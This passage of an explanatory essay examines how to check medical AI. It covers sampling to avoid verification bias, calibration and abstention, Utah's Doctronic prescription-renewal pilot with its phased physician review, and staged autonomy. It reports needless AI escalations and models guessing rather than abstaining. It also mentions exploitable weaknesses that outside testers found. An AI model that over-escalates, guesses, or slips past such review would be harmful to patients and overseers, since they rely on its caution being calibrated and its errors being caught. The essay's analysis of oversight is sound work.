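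Reviewers can fix this by also checking a random tenth of the other 9,500 answers. Those 950 answers should contain about 15 errors, which suggests that the filter missed about 150 in total. The reviewers would then read 1,450 answers instead of 10,000. The estimate is rough, because 15 errors in the sample could correspond to anything from about 80 to 250 missed errors, but even 80 would show that the filter isn't perfect.

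The sample has to be random. If doctors choose which unflagged answers to check, they will probably choose ones they doubt, find more than a tenth of the errors, and so overestimate how many remain in the unchecked answers. A clinic can still sample more answers about patients with kidney disease, for example, as long as it chooses at random within that group and allows for the extra sampling when it adds up the results.

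Mukundan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in hiring. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them, so it can't tell from its records whether it was right to reject the others. In a clinic, doctors may do the selecting themselves, without any software, if they look harder when the AI disagrees with them, as the dermatologists in Chanda's study did. Mistakes that the doctors and the AI both make will then seldom be counted.

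### Can a model say when it needs checking?

A model could greatly reduce the work of checking if it reliably estimated its own chance of being wrong. It would need to be well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. With the check from the first example, which corrects half of all errors and spoils 5% of right answers, a GP should check only answers with a stated confidence below about 91%, or lower if she counts her time.

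To help a GP choose which answers to check, a model's confidence has to be not only calibrated but also lower when the model is wrong than when it is right. A model that is right 97% of the time and states 97% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

Older models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their medical answers were right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) tested 12 LLMs on 1,965 multiple-choice questions and recorded how confident they said they were. Each model's average confidence was at most 5.4 percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Less accurate models also tended to be more confident, so a user who trusted the more confident of two models would often have picked the worse one.

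A model can also *abstain*, or decline to answer when it doesn't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models questions on many subjects and reports how often a model guessed instead of abstaining, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. This rate varies widely among leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

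These figures leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not error rates. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives about 12 wrong answers and abstains about eight times. A more cautious model answers 50 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest, so it gives two wrong answers and abstains 48 times. When the cautious model answers, it is right 96% of the time, against 87% for the first model. But a GP who uses it must find nearly half of her answers elsewhere. Which model is better for her depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and how quickly she can look things up.

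Recalling a fact is also easier to score than giving medical advice. A model's confidence in the 2.5 mg dose may be justified even if its advice omits the warning about painkillers. A clinic would benefit more from a model that can detect when an important fact about the patient is missing, and either request it or pass the case to a doctor.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions and passes some cases to doctors. Regulatory relief makes the pilot possible. According to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract.

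The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks up her prescriptions in a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, new illnesses, blood tests, allergies and everything else she takes. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It refers complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

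The amount of checking falls in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The original list of about 190 drugs includes both apixaban and ibuprofen, so the 82-year-old woman could use the system. The AI would ask what else she takes, which her GP forgot to do. But the pharmacy database wouldn't show tablets from a supermarket, so the AI would have to rely on her answer. The contract's list of questions also doesn't mention weight, which could matter if she had gained 3 kg, though the AI might ask about it anyway.

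### What the first results show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest too cautious.

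Because physicians reviewed every case, we can use these figures to estimate, without verification bias, how well the AI recognises cases that need a doctor. Out of 1,000 requests, it would escalate 280, and physicians would consider 193 of those escalations justified. It would recommend renewing the other 720, but physicians would want more information about 65 of them. By the physicians' judgement, 258 requests would therefore need a doctor's attention, and the AI would escalate about 75% of them.

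Second opinions produced a more favourable figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that when a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. By that standard, the AI escalated about 90% of the requests that needed escalation. But the second physician saw only the cases in which the first hesitated, so second opinions could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A second physician who read the other 91% might well have objected to some of them.

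Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, and neither news report gives the number of cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This comparison is sensible, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* includes it in the public reports expected from health pilots. But agreement doesn't show that a renewal was safe, because the reviewers worked from the information the AI had gathered. If the woman had forgotten to mention her ibuprofen, they would probably have approved the renewal too.

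Access to medical records would fill some of these gaps. A reviewer could see the woman's weight and creatinine, though still not the ibuprofen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require such access, and compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, because a busy doctor may approve a renewal without speaking to the patient. The state's presentation later listed improved records requirements among its changes to the pilot.

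About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. But the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. We should expect few reports of harm while doctors approve every renewal, and patients may not connect a bleed with a renewal weeks earlier.

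### Is Utah checking enough?

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state had extended the full review. Both would be cautious, but 250 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, if reviewers found no severe errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 2.4% if reviewers catch only half of such errors. After another 1,000 cases with no severe errors found in phase two, those upper limits would fall to 0.24% and 0.48%. A system that seriously endangered one patient in 1,000 would have about a 29% chance of passing both phases without a severe error.

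These figures depend on physicians reviewing all 1,000 patients in phase two, as the contract requires. Fierce Healthcare instead describes phase two as a 10% sample. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the accounts may differ because the plan changed. That would be a large change, because finding no errors in a sample of 100 patients would rule out only error rates above 3%.

In phase three, monthly samples would detect common problems quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and physicians review 200. If an update made the AI wrong 5% of the time, they would see about ten errors in the first month. If one renewal in 1,000 was dangerous, they would find one about every five months, or every ten months if they recognised only half of the dangerous renewals they reviewed. About ten patients would have received a dangerous renewal in five months, and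 about 20 in ten months.

A better plan would keep the random sample and add a full review of renewals where an error could do the most harm, such as those for anticoagulants. Alan Smith, the chair of the medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that these drugs should be treated differently. He was concerned that anticoagulants become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

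The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That answers the objection for phase one, but the board is mainly worried about what happens when the review stops. The American College of Physicians also opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

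Too much caution also has drawbacks. Needless escalations made up about 9% of all requests, and a patient who waits for a doctor may run out of an anticoagulant. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Under the checking rule, this would save k on cases where a doctor adds nothing, but the system would probably also approve some cases that need a doctor. The company should therefore test any new setting with full review again, because the old results would not apply to the changed system.

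The contract's greatest weakness is that its plan for the three phases sets no figure the AI must reach before moving on. The plan does list what to measure, including physicians' agreement with the AI. The data Doctronic offered beforehand also concerned a different task. In a company study of 500 telehealth visits, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, which is weak evidence of how safely it renews prescriptions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Starting with full review still seems defensible, because phase one produces such data at little risk to patients.

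### A doctor who approves every plan

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested a design that keeps full review permanently. They adapted Google's AMIE system so that it interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. After the interview, AMIE writes a summary, possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews and edits these, and the patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician approves it.

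The researchers tested this version with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians interviewed patients under the same restrictions and sent their work to a supervising physician. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than these clinicians, and the decisions after review were better too. Supervising AMIE took physicians less time than whole consultations had taken in an earlier study.

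The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians, who don't normally work by text chat or withhold all advice. A better final plan can come from a better draft, so the result doesn't show that the supervising physicians were good at catching AMIE's mistakes. These physicians saw AMIE's conclusions before forming their own, which can make people defer to them. A hospital that adopts this design should measure c by planting errors in some drafts during testing.

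The division of labour has a clear advantage over a GP typing a question into a chatbot, because AMIE can ask about painkillers, falls and recent weight, and the physician gets the answers before deciding. The disadvantage is that the review time per patient never falls. A clinic with ten times as many patients needs about ten times as many hours of review, even if physicians have changed nothing important in the last 3,000 plans.

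### Letting autonomy grow with evidence

Proposals for *staged autonomy* try to reduce this burden by giving an AI more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe three levels:

1. The AI monitors a patient's care and raises alerts, but does not act.
2. The AI recommends actions, and people review everything it produces.
3. The AI acts by itself on a few clearly defined tasks, under continued supervision.

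They want each increase in freedom to depend on evidence of reliability and stable behaviour, which seems right. But in describing the levels, they require only "sufficient" or "convincing" confirmation before an AI moves up. Clinics and developers could easily disagree about whether a system has reached that point, and a developer has a financial reason to conclude that it has.

The rule of three can make the standard more precise. For a task where a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, a regulator could require 3,000 randomly chosen cases with no severe errors, checked by reviewers who have shown they catch nearly all planted errors. For a riskier task, the limit might be 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 such cases. The regulator could also decide in advance what would return the system to full review, such as two severe errors in a month's sample or any major update, to avoid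 arguments about the standard after the results are in.

A regulator can also limit L by restricting the task. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, expects AI to begin with narrow tasks, such as renewals for stable patients, and to take on more as clinical evidence accumulates. He cites a newer Utah pilot in which Nolla Health's AI chooses acne treatments from a fixed list of topical products. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot will go through three stages of physician review. An initial prescription is harder than a renewal because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, so p is probably higher. But the wrong cream usually does less harm than the wrong anticoagulant, so lighter checking may still be reasonable.

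Permission for an easy task risks becoming permission for harder ones. Michelle Mello of Stanford University, whose commentary TechTarget describes, calls this "scope creep". She warns that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny. Utah's office had about 40 new proposals for pilots to consider when it addressed the medical board. The number of tasks could therefore grow faster than the supply of doctors to check them, even if each pilot's plan is sound. Giving every new task its own full review would slow this down.

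Utah hasn't decided what should follow the pilots. Its presentation lists four possibilities: AI working under physicians, a licence with a supervised "digital residency", evidence from structured trials, and monitoring throughout a system's life. These could be combined. A trial could show whether patients do better, a residency could show how the system behaves in local clinics, and monitoring could detect later changes.

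Sampling after the fact also helps little unless someone acts on the results. Mukundan and colleagues propose that organisations state in advance what evidence supports each use of an AI and what they will do if that support fails, including reconsidering past decisions. If a clinic discovers in a monthly sample that an AI renewed apixaban for a woman taking ibuprofen, which interacts with it, the clinic should correct her treatment and then ask its other apixaban patients what painkillers they take.
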